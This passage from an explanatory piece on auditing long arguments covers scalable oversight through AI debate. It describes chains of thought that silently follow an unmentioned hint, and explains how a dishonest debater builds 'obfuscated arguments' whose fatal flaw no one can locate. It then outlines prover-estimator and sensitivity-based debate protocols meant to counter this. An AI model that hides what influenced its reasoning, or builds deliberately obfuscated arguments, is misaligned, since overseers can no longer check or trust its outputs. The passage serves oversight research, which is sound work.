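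Some influences don't appear in the text. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favours a certain wrong answer. They picked 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had slightly affected many decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, so nobody could trace its influence as a link from one claim to another.

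### Long arguments without an obvious flaw

So far, the auditor has had something to look for, such as a figure without a source, but a long argument can also be wrong when every step looks fine. Researchers ran into this problem while studying AI debate, a proposed way to supervise models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models argue about an answer, and each can demand details about any step of the other's argument until they reach a point small enough for a person to judge.

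In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe trials in which human debaters argued over physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. To do this, the debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if their answer were wrong. They then defend that claim in the same way, and repeat the process. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected plenty of plausible false claims to build on.

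Barnes and Christiano give a simple example about a very large number that isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. One of the two statements must be false, but an opponent would have to make real progress towards factoring the number to know which. They don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could see that the argument is suspicious. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

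A model can produce an argument like this without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose claim 5 rested on 100 estimates, such as when each bus returns and how much charge it has left, and needed all of them to be right. If each is 99% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the argument has about a 37% chance of holding (0.99¹⁰⁰). A checker who looked at any one estimate would nearly always approve it. If exactly one is wrong, checking ten at random finds it only 10% of the time. The priority calculation doesn't help the checker choose which ones to check, because all 100 estimates get the same score.

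Barnes and Christiano conclude that a reader can trust a large argument only if random checking would find its flaws. Random checking would find them if the argument is small enough for the reader to check most of it, or if only many errors together could make the conclusion wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

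In the bus example, the estimator could give each of the 100 estimates a 99% chance of being correct and still doubt the conclusion. A prover that doesn't know where the error is can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable, so it loses. But a prover whose 100 estimates are all correct may also lose, because the difference between 99% and 100% is too small to demonstrate.

For this reason, the proof that an honest prover can win assumes *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without that assumption, using a similar amount of computation. The method therefore rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of its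 authors have since corrected the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler method for the same class of problems. The opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first model loses, or picks one of the smaller claims to examine. In the paper's example, a conclusion counts as true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose a model says 66 of 99 papers do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so the model is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A checker who picks one of the 66 at random then has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error, and ten picks would find one about 95% of the time.

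If the model's output lists only 50 of the 99 papers as supporting the conclusion, one wrong paper is enough to overturn it, so the checker would have to read all 50 to be sure. Under the new rules, the model loses for relying on such a narrow majority.

The new guarantee holds for each question separately instead of on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that only asks a person to judge individual claims can do substantially better. The work still grows quickly when the papers rely on other papers. With a 1 in 4 chance at each of three levels, a checker has a 1 in 64 chance of finding the error in one pass, and would need about 190 passes for a 95% chance. Checking everything could mean reading 99³ papers, or nearly a million.

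Both replies are mathematical proofs about idealised debates. They assume that the person judges the final small claim correctly, which is optimistic when specialists score 60.8% on test claims in their own field. The second also requires both sides to accept a rule for combining the smaller claims, such as following the majority of papers. The bus report has no agreed rule for weighing quiet streets against the cost of a grid upgrade.

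An auditor can still use the idea of stability without staging a debate, by working out how wrong each figure would have to be to change the conclusion. Claim 5 has little margin for error. Thirty-eight buses need 1,900 kilowatts, so the claim fails if the grid connection is more than 5% below the stated 2 megawatts, if the chargers need more than 52.6 kilowatts each, or if the city owns more than 40 buses. This changes the estimate for claim 2. The auditor gave it a 5% chance of being wrong, perhaps with a large error in mind, but a 60-kilowatt charger would be enough to reduce the number of buses that can charge at once to 33.
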